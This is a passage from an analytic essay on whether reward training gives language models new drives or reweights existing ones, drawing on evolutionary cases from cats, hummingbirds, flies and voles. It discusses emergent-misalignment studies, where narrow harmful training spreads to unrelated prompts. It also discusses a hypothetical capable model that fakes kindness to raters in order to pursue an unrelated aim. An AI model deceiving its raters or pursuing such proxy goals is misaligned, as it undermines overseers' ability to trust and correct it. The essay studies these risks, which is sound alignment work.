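Training has no mutation in this sense. It produces new behavior because a model uses the same weights for all its outputs. An update that makes one reply to the parcel customer more likely also slightly changes how the model answers questions about tax or poetry. The formula for π\* applies to prompts on which the model earns rewards. The model's behavior on other prompts depends on how the weights connect them to the training prompts.

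In experiments on "emergent misalignment", researchers train a model to imitate examples of one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving harmful medical advice, and find that it behaves badly elsewhere too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) tested such models on 822 prompts from a public chatbot site. The closer a prompt was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation, the worse the trained model's reply tended to be. The correlation between distance and badness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with −0.07 before the narrow training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that the training shifted a model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unseen ones.

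These models learned from examples rather than rewards, but reinforcement learning also works by changing shared weights. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting disposition is new. Those who explain behavior by personas, as Marks and colleagues do, can say that training promoted a villainous character the model had already learned in pretraining, which would be reweighting. Li, Dai and their coauthors reject this explanation. When they told a model to play an evil character, how bad its replies were did not depend on distance from any training data. This is evidence against a wholesale switch to another character, but it does not rule out a character that appears more readily in situations like those in training.

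### When selection behaves like gradient descent

Developers train models by gradient descent, which calculates which direction to change each weight to improve the score, then moves all the weights a small step in those directions. Mutation is random, but under certain conditions mutation and selection together approximate a gradient step.

In a simple model of evolution, a parent's genome is a list of numbers. The parent has two offspring, an exact copy and a mutant whose numbers differ by tiny random amounts, and the fitter of the two is more likely to become the next parent. If raising the first number improves fitness and changing the second has no effect, mutants with a higher first number become the next parent slightly more than half the time, and mutants with a lower one slightly less than half. Increases and decreases in the second number are passed on equally often, so they cancel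 out over many generations. On average, the lineage moves in the direction in which fitness rises fastest, as it would under gradient descent.

The proof of this result assumes that:

- each genome has a fixed fitness, whatever other organisms are doing
- the genome is a list of fixed length whose numbers can vary continuously
- mutations are equally likely in every direction
- mutations are vanishingly small
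- the population consists of one parent or its two offspring
- lineages do not exchange genes

A larger population that does exchange genes gives a similar result if every gene eventually spreads through the whole population or disappears, which rules out a split into separate species. No real organism meets all these conditions. For example, DNA is made of discrete letters, and a gazelle's fitness changes when cheetahs become faster.

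Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* reaches a similar result without assuming that fitness is fixed. Its model organisms reproduce asexually, and their environment may change with every generation. As long as they differ only slightly from one another, their average genome moves uphill in the logarithm of fitness, by a distance proportional to the genetic variance. Variance therefore plays the role of the step size that a developer chooses in training. A population of identical organisms does not move until mutation makes them differ.

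The approximation has limits even where the conditions hold. Randomness in training comes mostly from using a small batch of examples at each step. If every example pushes two particular weights in the same direction, those weights always move together, whereas random mutations would change them independently. Step sizes may also differ. The mathematics does not imply that models will acquire the drives that animals did.

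Still, the result counts against a simple contrast in which evolution installs new dispositions and training reweights existing ones. Both processes take small steps toward a higher score, and many small steps can produce something new. Pretraining, for example, uses gradient descent to turn random weights into a model that can write in the voice of an honest adviser. If reinforcement learning seldom installs new dispositions, the reason must be that it stops early, that the penalty holds it back or that a suitable disposition is already available, not that it uses gradient descent.

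### New drives from old parts

Whether training has added anything also depends on what counts as an addition. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small language models two operations on five-digit numbers: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none of them solved any of 150 problems that mixed the two in sequences of two to four steps, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

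After reinforcement learning on such sequences, two of the models still solved none. The third got 48 percent right on a single attempt. Qu checked the records and found that this model had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts before the training, so the reward had a few successes to strengthen. After seeing 100 worked examples of mixed sequences, one of the models that had failed completely solved 6 percent of the problems before reinforcement learning and 45 percent after it.

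These results fit the rule that zero stays zero, provided that "zero" means too rare to turn up in practice. Whether the successful model learned something new depends on what counts as new. It had both operations at the start, so it gained no basic skills, but the set of problems it could reliably solve changed greatly.

Other experiments divide in the same way. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning created new combinations of skills in models that had already mastered the separate parts. When a model had instead memorized the combined task, it could match its later performance even before reinforcement learning, given only 32 attempts per problem. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models learned to build arithmetic expressions that equal a target number, then solved larger problems with expressions of a shape they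 had not seen in training.

Reinforcement learning looks most like reweighting when its effects are examined word by word. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 120 competition mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top choice for the next word or word fragment wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent by itself.

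So reinforcement learning had changed few of the model's choices. But making the original model's likely continuations even likelier did not consistently improve its results on these problems. The useful changes were at particular points, and each one affected everything the model wrote afterward. Describing the training word by word makes it look like a minor adjustment, even though it nearly doubled the number of correct solutions.

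All of these experiments concern skills, and applying them to drives is a further step, but the logic is the same. An animal could have a taste for sugar that only triggers swallowing, and a separate reward circuit that responds to warmth. If a mutation connects the taste to the circuit, the animal's descendants will seek sugar for its own sake, which is a new drive made from old parts. "How natural selection built drives from inherited neural machinery" covers real cases of such rewiring.

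Something similar could happen in a language model. A pretrained model can tell whether a person in a text is pleased, and it can write characters who pursue a plan over many steps. If reward training combined these abilities, the model might pursue its users' approval in situations where none of the characters it learned from would have done so. An optimist would call this reweighting because the model already had both abilities, while a pessimist would call it installing because the drive is new.

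Drives are the right thing to count for the argument about proxies, because a drive can diverge from what the developer intended whether its parts are old or new. The claim that reinforcement learning "seldom installs" a drive should therefore mean that the starting model already showed the drive, in a range of situations and within a stated number of attempts, and not just that it had all the necessary concepts.

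### Machinery and dispositions

The pessimist's first premise is about inherited machinery, while the optimist talks about existing dispositions. The two overlap but are not the same. Machinery includes an animal's senses, capacity to learn and innate reward circuits, and it often produces a disposition only after some experience. A child who has never seen a mango has no tendency to reach for mangoes, but she will soon develop that tendency once she tastes them, because she has an innate liking for sweetness.

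In Grimmer's model, an organism's genes determine both the initial weights of its neural network and the rule by which the network learns during life. Selection can therefore produce birds that recognize a predator from birth or birds that learn quickly which animals are dangerous. Reinforcement learning on a language model, by contrast, changes the weights directly. The developer chooses the learning rule and the source of the reward, and training normally changes neither.

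Animals are born with part of the system that scores their behavior. An innate reward circuit guides a young animal's learning roughly as raters' scores guide a model's training. When selection altered such a circuit, it changed what animals would learn to pursue throughout their lives. A pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge about what people approve of, but the reward that trains it comes from outside the model.

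If "machinery" means only this equipment, the first premise is true, and anyone who thinks evolution started from nothing is wrong. But a population of animals with elaborate nervous systems can contain no criterion-seekers, so we can't infer the starting shares in the worked example from the premise. If "machinery" also includes dispositions, the premise is still plausible, because ancestral animals already approached food and mates. But none of them tended to seek descendants as such, whereas the optimist claims that pretrained models do have a tendency to help people. To extend the argument to those models, a pessimist has to show either that this tendency has too small a share to become dominant or that reward training can build a new drive before it does.

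## How natural selection built drives from inherited neural machinery

The pessimist first claims that natural selection modified existing machinery. Biologists believed this about bodies long before they could check it in brains. In a 1977 essay, *Evolution and Tinkering*, the molecular biologist François Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer, who uses whatever is lying about, such as an old bicycle wheel to make a roulette wheel, whereas an engineer orders materials to fit a plan. Jacob wrote that evolution likewise made wings out of legs and part of the ear out of a piece of jaw.

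Jacob thought the human brain had a similar history. A large new cortex had grown over an older system of nerves and hormones without fully controlling it. He compared this to adding a jet engine to a horse cart. Neuroscientists have since dropped the idea of a new brain stacked on an old one, because fish and reptiles also have a counterpart of the cortex. The more modest claim that very old circuits for hunger and sex are still in use has held up much better.

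### Circuits that vertebrates share

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, helps regulate hunger, thirst, body temperature and sex. Neurons that release the chemical dopamine help an animal learn which actions are worth repeating. Lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours roughly 500 million years ago, have both a hypothalamus and dopamine neurons. In mice and zebrafish, fasting makes one gene in the hypothalamus more active. Switching on the neurons that use this gene makes a well-fed mouse eat.

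The broadest comparison, by Lauren O'Connell and Hans Hofmann in 2012, mapped the activity of 10 genes involved in social behavior and reward across 88 species of fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. It covered 12 brain regions, including parts of the hypothalamus and the dopamine system. The overall pattern had changed very little in 450 million years. This is good evidence that vertebrates inherited the same regions, but weaker evidence that the regions do the same job in every species, since a region can keep its pattern of gene activity while its role changes.

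Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed a theory of how such circuits work together, described in an essay in Asterisk. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts life with very little knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by the genes and supplies the rewards from which the rest of the brain learns. On this account, squirrels and people have similar equipment for learning but learn very different things because their innate rewards differ.

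The essay acknowledges that the theory's details are unproven, but some findings fit it. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect selection to have put most of the species-specific detail. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each connected to its own compartment of the fly's learning center.

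If Byrnes is right, Pope's observation that an animal's brain learns from scratch is true of the cortex but not of the circuits that reward it. Selection could then fairly easily change what an animal wants, because it would not have to change the cortex. It might change what a sensor detects, where the sensor's signal goes, or how much the signal counts. Any of these changes can alter what the animal seeks, and biologists have found examples of each.

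### Sweet taste in cats and hummingbirds

Most mammals detect sugar with a receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. A closely related pair, T1R1 and T1R3, detects amino acids, the building blocks of protein, and gives food a savory taste. Cats are indifferent to sugar, but their sense of taste is otherwise much like that of other mammals. They like certain amino acids and avoid bitter food.

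Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, traced this indifference to a single broken gene. The cat's gene for T1R3 is intact and active in its taste buds, but its gene for T1R2 lacks a stretch of 247 DNA letters. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and 247 is not a multiple of three, so the deletion garbles the rest of the gene and soon produces a stop signal. The researchers found no T1R2 protein in the taste buds. They then checked six more cats, a tiger and a cheetah, and all had the same deletion.

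Cats lost a sensor and, with it, the drive toward sugar. It is less clear whether selection favored the loss. The broken gene has since accumulated several more stop signals, which suggests that selection was no longer preserving it. Li and colleagues could not determine whether the gene broke before or after the ancestors of cats stopped eating plants. Several other lineages of meat-eaters lost the same gene independently, according to the review *A Matter of Taste*, but otters and ferrets kept a working copy on a similar diet.

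Birds also lost T1R2, probably in their dinosaur ancestors, so it is puzzling that hummingbirds live mostly on nectar and strongly prefer sugar water to plain water. Their closest living relatives, the swifts, eat insects. Baldwin, Toda and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds*, put the savory receptors of a hummingbird, a chicken and a chimney swift into cultured cells and exposed them to sugars and amino acids. The swift and chicken receptors responded to amino acids but did not respond to sugar at any concentration tested. The hummingbird receptor responded strongly to sucrose, glucose and fructose.

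The researchers then built hybrids of the chicken and hummingbird receptors to find which differences mattered. Chicken T1R3 responded to sugar after they replaced 19 amino acids scattered across one part of it, provided its partner T1R1 came from a hummingbird. Smaller sets of these replacements did not work. The hummingbird's new sense of sweetness therefore took many mutations, spread over both halves of a receptor that its ancestors had used to taste protein.

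The altered receptor's responses also predict much of what the birds will drink. Captive hummingbirds stopped drinking plain water after three or four licks, or about a quarter of a second, which is too fast for digestion to affect the choice. They drank erythritol, which activates the receptor but provides no usable energy, as readily as sucrose. They showed little interest in aspartame, which tastes sweet to people but does not activate the hummingbird receptor. Only three or four captive birds took part, but wild birds in the Santa Monica Mountains behaved similarly.

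Sucralose was an exception. It activates the receptor, but wild hummingbirds rejected it, even when it was mixed with sugar. Presumably it also triggers some other taste they dislike, so the sweet receptor alone does not determine what they drink.

Cockburn, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off*, dated the change by reconstructing the receptors of extinct birds from the genes of living ones. The last common ancestor of swifts and hummingbirds, which lived at least 42 million years ago, had a receptor that responded only to amino acids. By the time of the last common ancestor of all hummingbirds, at least 22 million years ago, the receptor also responded to sugar. Most living hummingbirds have a receptor that still responds to both, and wild ones took long drinks of water containing high concentrations of the amino acids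 that activate it. Cockburn and colleagues suggest that sugar and amino acids may taste the same to a hummingbird.

Taste cells generally have fixed connections to the brain, so anything that activates a savory cell triggers the same response as savory food. If that holds for hummingbirds, selection changed the sensor and left the rest of the appetite for savory food as it was. This is a reasonable inference, but neither team traced the nerves involved.

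This change has elements of both installing and reweighting. The drive was new, since a swift-like ancestor that could not taste sugar had no tendency to seek its taste, but it relies almost entirely on machinery that already existed. Baldwin and colleagues think the mammalian sweet receptor probably evolved from an amino acid receptor in a similar way, much earlier in vertebrate history. If so, selection also produced the human sweet tooth, the pessimist's favorite example of a proxy, by converting a taste for protein.

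### Mate preference in fruit flies

A male fruit fly tastes the waxy coating on another fly's body by tapping it with his foreleg. Females of *Drosophila melanogaster* carry a compound that encourages males of their own species to court. The same compound discourages males of *D. simulans*, a close relative that split from *D. melanogaster* two to three million years ago. Both reactions are useful because matings between the two species produce offspring that die or are sterile.

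Seeholzer, Seppo and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of a central neural circuit underlies Drosophila mate preferences*, looked for where the two species diverge. The same type of sensory neuron in the foreleg detects the compound in both species and responds about equally strongly, so the difference does not arise there. When the researchers used light to activate these neurons, *D. melanogaster* males courted more and *D. simulans* males courted less.

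The signal travels from the leg toward a group of brain neurons called P1, which set off courtship in both species. When the researchers activated P1 in *D. simulans* males, the males would court almost anything, including a small rotating magnet. The signal can reach P1 by two routes, one that excites it directly and one that passes through neurons that inhibit it. The excitation outweighs the inhibition in *D. melanogaster*, but in *D. simulans* the two cancel out and P1 stays inactive. When the researchers cut the inhibitory route in *D. simulans* with a laser, stimulating the pathway excited P1, though less than in *D. melanogaster*.

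The sensor and the course of the wiring were therefore the same, but the strength of the connections had changed. Seeholzer and colleagues describe this as a reweighting of excitatory and inhibitory inputs. Optimists about AI have a different kind of reweighting in mind, that of dispositions. But the word shouldn't be reassuring in either sense, since adjusting the strength of old connections in the flies was enough to turn an attraction into an aversion. The adjustment did, however, change only which females a male courts. Males of both species still court females, as their common ancestor surely did.

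Selection can only act on differences that exist within a species, and strains of *D. melanogaster* do differ in how reliably their males avoid females of other species. *Strain variation identifies a neural substrate for behavioral evolution in Drosophila* found no sign that the difference comes from the sensors, and traced it to the brain circuits that process the signal.

In a third species, *D. yakuba*, evolution changed both a sensor and the input to P1. Coleman, Morantte and colleagues (2024), in *A modular circuit coordinates the diversification of courtship strategies*, studied a compound that discourages *D. melanogaster* males and has no apparent effect on *D. simulans* males. In *D. yakuba*, it excites males enough to let them follow a female in complete darkness. A set of foreleg neurons had become sensitive to the compound, and these neurons signal to one subset of P1. Rockefeller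 University's *In studying the mating rituals of fruit flies* describes this as plugging new inputs into basic circuits without developing new pathways from scratch.

The compound is a poor guide to a suitable mate. Both male and female *D. yakuba* flies carry it, and so do *D. simulans* females, which *D. yakuba* males court as vigorously as females of their own species. The two species probably evolved in different places, so courting *D. simulans* females would have done the males little harm at the time.

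### A fly that prefers a toxic fruit

*Drosophila sechellia* lives only in the Seychelles, where it feeds and lays its eggs on noni, a fruit that is toxic to most of its relatives. It split from *D. simulans* only about 250,000 years ago, according to the review *Evolution of olfactory circuits in insects*. Its relatives are at best slightly attracted to the smell of noni, and two of the acids responsible for that smell repel them.

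Auer, Khallaf and colleagues, in *Olfactory receptor and circuit evolution promote host specialisation* (2020), compared the parts of the brain that respond to noni fruit in *D. sechellia* and *D. melanogaster*. They found that the same channels for detecting the fruit responded in both species, but some responded much more strongly in *D. sechellia*.

To find out which of these mattered, the researchers released flies in a wind tunnel, 85 centimeters downwind of noni juice, and counted how many reached it within ten minutes. *D. sechellia* flies without a working Or22a receptor mostly failed. Giving them the *D. melanogaster* version of the receptor helped only after the researchers changed three of its amino acids to match those of *D. sechellia*. *D. melanogaster* flies with the *D. sechellia* receptor also became more attracted to noni.

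The *D. simulans* version of Or22a restored the attraction to noni almost completely, even though *D. simulans* flies do not share the preference, so retuning of the receptor cannot be the whole explanation. Auer and colleagues therefore looked for other differences. *D. sechellia* has three times as many neurons with this receptor as its relatives, and the part of the brain that receives their signals is nearly twice as large. The neurons that carry the signal onward have an extra branch, which reaches into a region involved in innate reactions to smells. This branch grows even in flies that lack the receptor, so it does not depend on experiencing the smell.

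Nobody has yet established what the extra branch does, but the extra sensory neurons are better understood. *Olfactory sensory neuron population expansions influence projection neuron adaptation* (2024) describes experiments that activated or silenced some of them, and concludes that having more of them helps a fly follow the smell of noni more strongly and persistently. The extra neurons are not enough on their own either, because the flies with the *D. melanogaster* receptor had them and still failed in the wind tunnel.

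The preference also depends on whether the fly accepts the fruit once it reaches it. Matsuo, Sugaya and colleagues (2007), in *Odorant-Binding Proteins OBP57d and OBP57e Affect Taste Perception and Host-Plant Preference*, removed two genes from *D. melanogaster* and replaced them with the versions from *D. simulans* or *D. sechellia*. The flies' egg-laying preferences shifted toward those of the species that supplied the genes.

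The noni preference therefore required changes to sensors, to the strength of the response and probably to connections. A form of *D. yakuba* from the island of Mayotte has also adapted to noni, but it has neither the altered receptor nor the extra neurons, so its similar preference must have evolved through changes to other parts.

### Pair bonds in voles

Prairie voles usually form lasting bonds with a mate, and meadow voles usually do not. In males, bonding depends partly on vasopressin, a hormone the brain releases during mating. Both species have vasopressin and a receptor for it, but male prairie voles have many more of these receptors in the ventral pallidum, a region involved in reward, than male meadow voles do.

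In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues used a harmless virus to carry the prairie vole's receptor gene into the ventral pallidum of male meadow voles. Each male lived with a female for a day and then could choose between her and a stranger. The treated males spent much more time huddled against their partner than against the stranger. Meadow voles did not show this preference if they were untreated, received the gene elsewhere or received a different gene. A drug that blocks one kind of dopamine receptor prevented the preference in the treated males, so the new attachment relied on a reward system that meadow voles already had.

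In this experiment the researchers changed the strength of a response, and the animals began to seek the company of one particular female. Of all these cases it comes closest to a new goal, since a meadow vole normally treats a familiar mate much like any other. The experiment shows that a small change to inherited machinery can produce an attachment. But the researchers made that change, not natural selection, so the experiment does not show that prairie voles acquired their attachments in the same way. There is reason to doubt that they did. In 2006 Sabine Fink and colleagues found that many vole species that do not form pair bonds have the stretch of DNA that some biologists had credited with the difference between prairie and meadow voles.

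A later result casts doubt on explanations of bonding that rely on any single receptor. Drugs that block the receptor for oxytocin, a hormone similar to vasopressin, had stopped prairie voles from bonding, and many researchers therefore thought the receptor was essential. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli, Nirao Shah and colleagues bred prairie voles that lacked it from birth. Males and females still bonded, and mothers still gave birth and nursed, although fewer of their pups survived to weaning.

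This does not contradict the 2004 experiment, which concerned a different receptor. Other systems may have taken over as the voles grew up, or the drugs may also have been affecting something else. Either way, more than one system seems to support the bond. This makes it harder to trace a drive to a single gene, but it fits Jacob's description of evolution as a tinkerer that adds parts at different times, some of them overlapping.

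### Yudkowsky on building from old parts

Yudkowsky accepts this picture of evolution. In a published conversation, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asks him whether an AI could learn real ethics as a child does, or would learn only to avoid getting caught. Yudkowsky replies that children's morals depend on an innate "parts list", and that evolution builds everything out of "the pieces that were already lying around for building other things".

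He bases this on a rough calculation. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds about 750 megabytes. If 90 percent of that does nothing, and 10 percent of the rest controls the brain's wiring, only 7.5 megabytes are left for all of our instincts. A useful mutation may also need hundreds or thousands of generations to spread before others can build on it. Both percentages are guesses, but even if the result is wrong by a factor of ten, a new instinct would still have to be a small addition to something that already worked.

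He gives empathy as an example. Our ancestors could gain a lot from doing favors for one another, but to do that they had to know what other people would like. They could already predict what others would do by letting their own brain imitate the other person's. A simple addition was to notice how it felt to be in that state. People with some tendency to share the feelings they imagined would be better at building goodwill, which is why we wince when we see someone drop a rock on their foot.

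If Yudkowsky is right, selection produced empathy by linking an existing ability to predict people with existing feelings of pain and pleasure. Most of us value empathy far more than a sweet tooth. But nobody has tested this account the way Seeholzer and colleagues tested courtship in flies, and Yudkowsky himself says that we cannot explain how genes build empathy.

The conversation also limits how far a pessimist can rely on the first step. Yudkowsky thinks that human instincts reflect a slow search through small genomes under particular ancestral conditions, and that gradient descent on a huge network will not reproduce them. He does not think that reusing old parts makes evolution and AI training alike. On that view, the fact that humans evolved empathy and a sweet tooth gives us little reason to expect either empathy or that particular kind of proxy in an AI.

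### No ancestor that wanted descendants

Most of this evidence comes from comparisons between close relatives, which were bound to share most of their parts, and it cannot explain how the first reward circuit arose. Evolution may have built goals from nothing when animals first evolved neurons, well over 500 million years ago. But it did not build the sex drive or the taste for sweetness in mammals from nothing, because their ancestors had already been eating and mating with the help of a hypothalamus and dopamine for hundreds of millions of years.

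The first step therefore holds for dispositions as well as circuits. The ancestors of hummingbirds already liked savory food, and the ancestors of *D. sechellia* already flew toward fruit.

As far as anyone can tell, those ancestors had no representation of reproductive success. Many animals do not even seem to represent the immediate purpose of what they do. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions experiments in which beavers plugged holes when they heard running water but ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced. A beaver that understood what a dam is for would have repaired those leaks. Wanting to leave descendants requires much more understanding than knowing what a dam is for.

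In terms of the earlier worked example, the starting share of criterion-seekers was zero in all of these lineages, so the evidence from cats, hummingbirds, flies and voles doesn't show what selection would have done with an animal that wanted descendants.

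## Why inherited machinery still yielded proxies

Animals that inherited senses and reward circuits still evolved proxy drives, so a complete lack of machinery can't explain those drives. The third step in the pessimist's argument is that AI training shares whatever does explain them. People have suggested at least five causes, and some fit language models much better than others.

| Possible cause of proxies in animals | Does it apply to a pretrained language model? |
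|---|---|
| Animals had to eat and mate before any of them could understand why | Mostly not, because pretraining comes before reward training |
| No ancestor represented fitness, so selection had no desire for it to strengthen | Probably not, because the model has a concept of helping people |
| Genes can set innate reward circuits but cannot easily attach rewards to concepts that an animal learns during life | Disputed |
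| Cues such as sweetness went along with fitness so closely that selection seldom favored one over the other | Yes |
| Linking a sensor to an existing reward circuit took the smallest genetic change | Disputed |

Several of these causes may have acted together. If AI training lacks one of them, another could still produce proxies.

### What an animal would have to know

Economists have built models of why people want anything besides descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, imagine an animal that can accept or refuse an option, such as eating some food it has found. Let δ be the animal's estimate of how much eating would change its chance of surviving to reproduce. The animal may also like eating for its own sake, by an amount *y*. If surviving to reproduce has a value of 1, the animal eats whenever:

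*y* + δ > 0

If the estimates are always right, the best value of *y* is zero, because an animal that wants only to reproduce will then eat exactly when eating helps it reproduce. If the estimates contain errors, some liking or dislike for eating itself nearly always improves the animal's decisions.

Suppose the animal always underestimates the benefit of eating by 3 percentage points. When eating would raise its chance of reproducing by 2 points, it expects a loss of 1 and leaves the food. A liking for food worth 3 points corrects this mistake. If a leopard is nearby and eating would lower the animal's chance by 5 points, it expects a loss of 8, which the liking reduces only to 5, so it still stays away. But errors are rarely this constant. In a season when the animal's estimates are right, the same liking makes it eat even when eating lowers its chance by 2 points.

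More accurate estimates would avoid this problem, but genes can't easily supply them. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that mutations can easily make a sexual urge stronger or weaker. It is far harder for genes to encode the fact that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 percent chance of leading to a successful birth, or that this chance depends on age and health. Selection can also favor people who like carrots a little more without giving anyone the concept of vitamin A. People can't learn by trial and error how each nutrient affects the chance of a healthy birth either, because that would take too long to be useful.

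Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar conclusion. Over evolutionary history, selection can build in the fact that food is good for survival, but only the individual can find out where the food is today. For example, partners with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to us, so we can prefer them without knowing anything about immune systems. In their model, hunter-gatherers who want offspring and also want certain other things for their own sake can make the best choices possible with the information available, so selection would not tend to remove the other wants.

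Both models are simplified and aren't evidence about real ancestors, but in each the individual already wants offspring and still benefits from proxy drives, because they make up for what it doesn't know. A language model that wants to help people could acquire proxies in the same way. If it underestimates how much an apology calms an angry customer, a liking for apologies would improve its replies. Reward training could also correct the estimate, much more easily than genes could correct an individual's, because it changes the weights that store the model's knowledge as well as those behind its drives.

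### Eating first and understanding later

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a hypothetical squirrel that wants only to pass on its genes and hides nuts as part of a plan to do so. It might well do better than real squirrels, which in some studies leave more than 70 percent of their nuts unrecovered. But it would have to understand winter, food and mating, and how they are connected. Squirrels had to survive many winters before any of them could have had a brain like that.

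Understanding that comes later does not necessarily remove an older drive. People now know a great deal about nutrition and still like sugar.

A pretrained model learns in the opposite order. It can explain what a refund is and why a customer would want one before anyone rewards it for dealing with customers. Timing could still matter if a developer rewards a model for work it does not yet understand, but this cause of proxy goals is mostly absent for ordinary requests.

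Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think AIs are fairly likely to go through a squirrel-like stage, because gradient descent tends to pick up whatever most easily improves behavior at that moment. This claim is about which changes are easy, so it could be true even of a model that understood its task perfectly.

### A desire that no ancestor had

Our distant ancestors did not know about genes, so none of them could want to spread their own. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, a 2025 forum post, treats this as the important difference between evolution and AI training. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, such as raters' scores.) A language model already has some understanding of kindness, so we should in principle be able to find that understanding inside the model and increase its influence.

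The post's author thinks training strengthens whatever processes in the model produced the rewarded reply, so a developer who feeds the model samples of kind replies may do little more than make pleasant words more likely and nasty ones less likely. A better method is to begin with a conversation in which one person is very kind and have the model answer as that person. The character's kindness then helps produce the reply, so training should strengthen that kindness.

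More understanding does not always help this method. A very clever model might work out which replies the raters want and give them to serve some unrelated aim. Training would then strengthen that reasoning and do little to change the aim. The author therefore suggests that developers instill the right motives while a model is still fairly limited and improve its abilities afterward. The model would need to understand kindness well enough to imitate it, but not be clever enough to fake it for its own purposes.

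The author also gives two reasons the method might fail. The concept a model uses when it talks about kindness may differ from the one it uses when it plays a kind character. Even a small error in the concept could be disastrous in a system much more intelligent than people. The author would therefore aim for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, rather than kindness itself.

### The grandchild test

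A commenter under the post proposed a test of whether a missing concept was the problem. Early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbors', and that number tracks fitness much better than sweetness or sex does. If understanding a thing were enough for selection to make us want it, we should have evolved an overriding desire for grandchildren.

The commenter finds no such desire on introspection. They find the thought of a couple of grandchildren nicer than that of none, but the thought of a hundred is worse. Their wish to read books affects their daily life far more than any thought of children or grandchildren does.

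The commenter suggests four other obstacles:

- It took too much thought to work out, for example, which friendships would eventually lead to more grandchildren.
- Our ancestors were not clever enough to plan that far ahead.
- Selection could only adapt existing machinery.
- The path from genes to goals is so indirect that no small genetic change would have produced this goal.

The commenter thinks AI training will face versions of most of these obstacles. For instance, models also have limited time to think, and training may work by adapting machinery that was useful before. The model would then end up with a collection of imperfect proxies for the intended goal, though perhaps somewhat better ones than ours.

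In reply, the post's author agrees that having a concept is not enough. Selection can strengthen a motive only if four conditions hold:

1. The motive sometimes occurs and guides the animal's plans.
2. The animal carries out those plans.
3. The plans are a successful strategy.
4. Genetic changes can make all of this more or less likely.

Nobody could plan to increase their genetic fitness before anyone had the concept. People may have wanted grandchildren, but perhaps they seldom carried out long plans to get them, or did no better when they tried. The author concedes that this makes the theory consistent with the evidence but not a better explanation than its rivals.

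The test refutes the simplest form of the optimist's argument, in which selection can make a creature want something as long as the creature has a concept of it. It is less clear that our ancestors would have gained much from the desire. The commenter claims that replacing all of a person's child-related motives with a count of grandchildren would raise fitness now, and probably would have in the ancestral environment. But a forager who looked after a baby only when she expected this to bring her more grandchildren would need to know a great deal about infant health. Ordinary tenderness might well serve her better, as Samuelson and Swinkels's model would predict.

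A desire for grandchildren added to the older motives would have been safer. It would also have changed behavior less, since the older motives already led to eating, having sex and caring for children. A motive with only a small advantage can take thousands of years to become common, as the numerical example of cue-seekers and criterion-seekers showed.

There may be a similar explanation for why people would dislike having a hundred grandchildren. Hardly any of our ancestors could have had so many, so selection could rarely favor people who would have welcomed them. A desire that leveled off at ordinary numbers would have worked about as well as one with no limit. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* observes that the best outcome by a given measure is often an extreme one. In extreme cases, someone who likes having grandchildren behaves very differently from someone who wants as many as possible.

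A pretrained model meets the author's four conditions better than our ancestors did. It can write as a person who wants to help, raters reward many of the resulting replies, and gradient descent can adjust every weight involved. It remains uncertain whether the wish to help produces those replies. If a stock apology earns the same score, training may strengthen the habit of apologizing and leave the wish to help unchanged.

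### What genes can point to

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that genes have trouble attaching rewards to any learned concept. Signals from the eye enter the brain at a predictable place, so genes can specify a circuit that detects something like a cute face and triggers a reward. But a child learns the concept of death from experience, and the neurons that encode it probably differ from person to person. Turner concludes that genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and triggers fear.

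Turner considers whether genes could get around this by connecting a reward to the place where the brain keeps its concept of a person. That would work only if the place were about the same in every brain, relative to the areas that detect edges and shapes, but the brains of people born blind develop a very different layout. The reward would be connected to the wrong place in their brains, and they would lack any concern for others that depended on it. Turner first put the chance that genes can reach such concepts at under 4 percent, raised it to 8 after a conversation with another researcher, and then lowered it to 3.

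Several commenters think genes have more access than this. One notes that organisms regulated hunger, danger and reproduction long before complex brains evolved. On this view, newer parts of the brain learn to predict signals from the older systems, which ties learned concepts to those systems without any gene having to locate the concepts. For example, just thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off an old fear response. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this possibility, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

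Another commenter cites imprinting. A newly hatched chick has a simple innate circuit that responds to large moving things nearby, which in normal conditions are almost always its parents. The chick uses this crude signal to learn what its parents look like, and then follows only them. But if the first large moving thing is a person or a glider, the chick becomes attached to that instead. The commenter thinks sexual attraction develops in a similar way, and that this explains why people can find pictures arousing. Turner replies that imprinting depends on things the chick can see, so genes never had to locate a learned concept.

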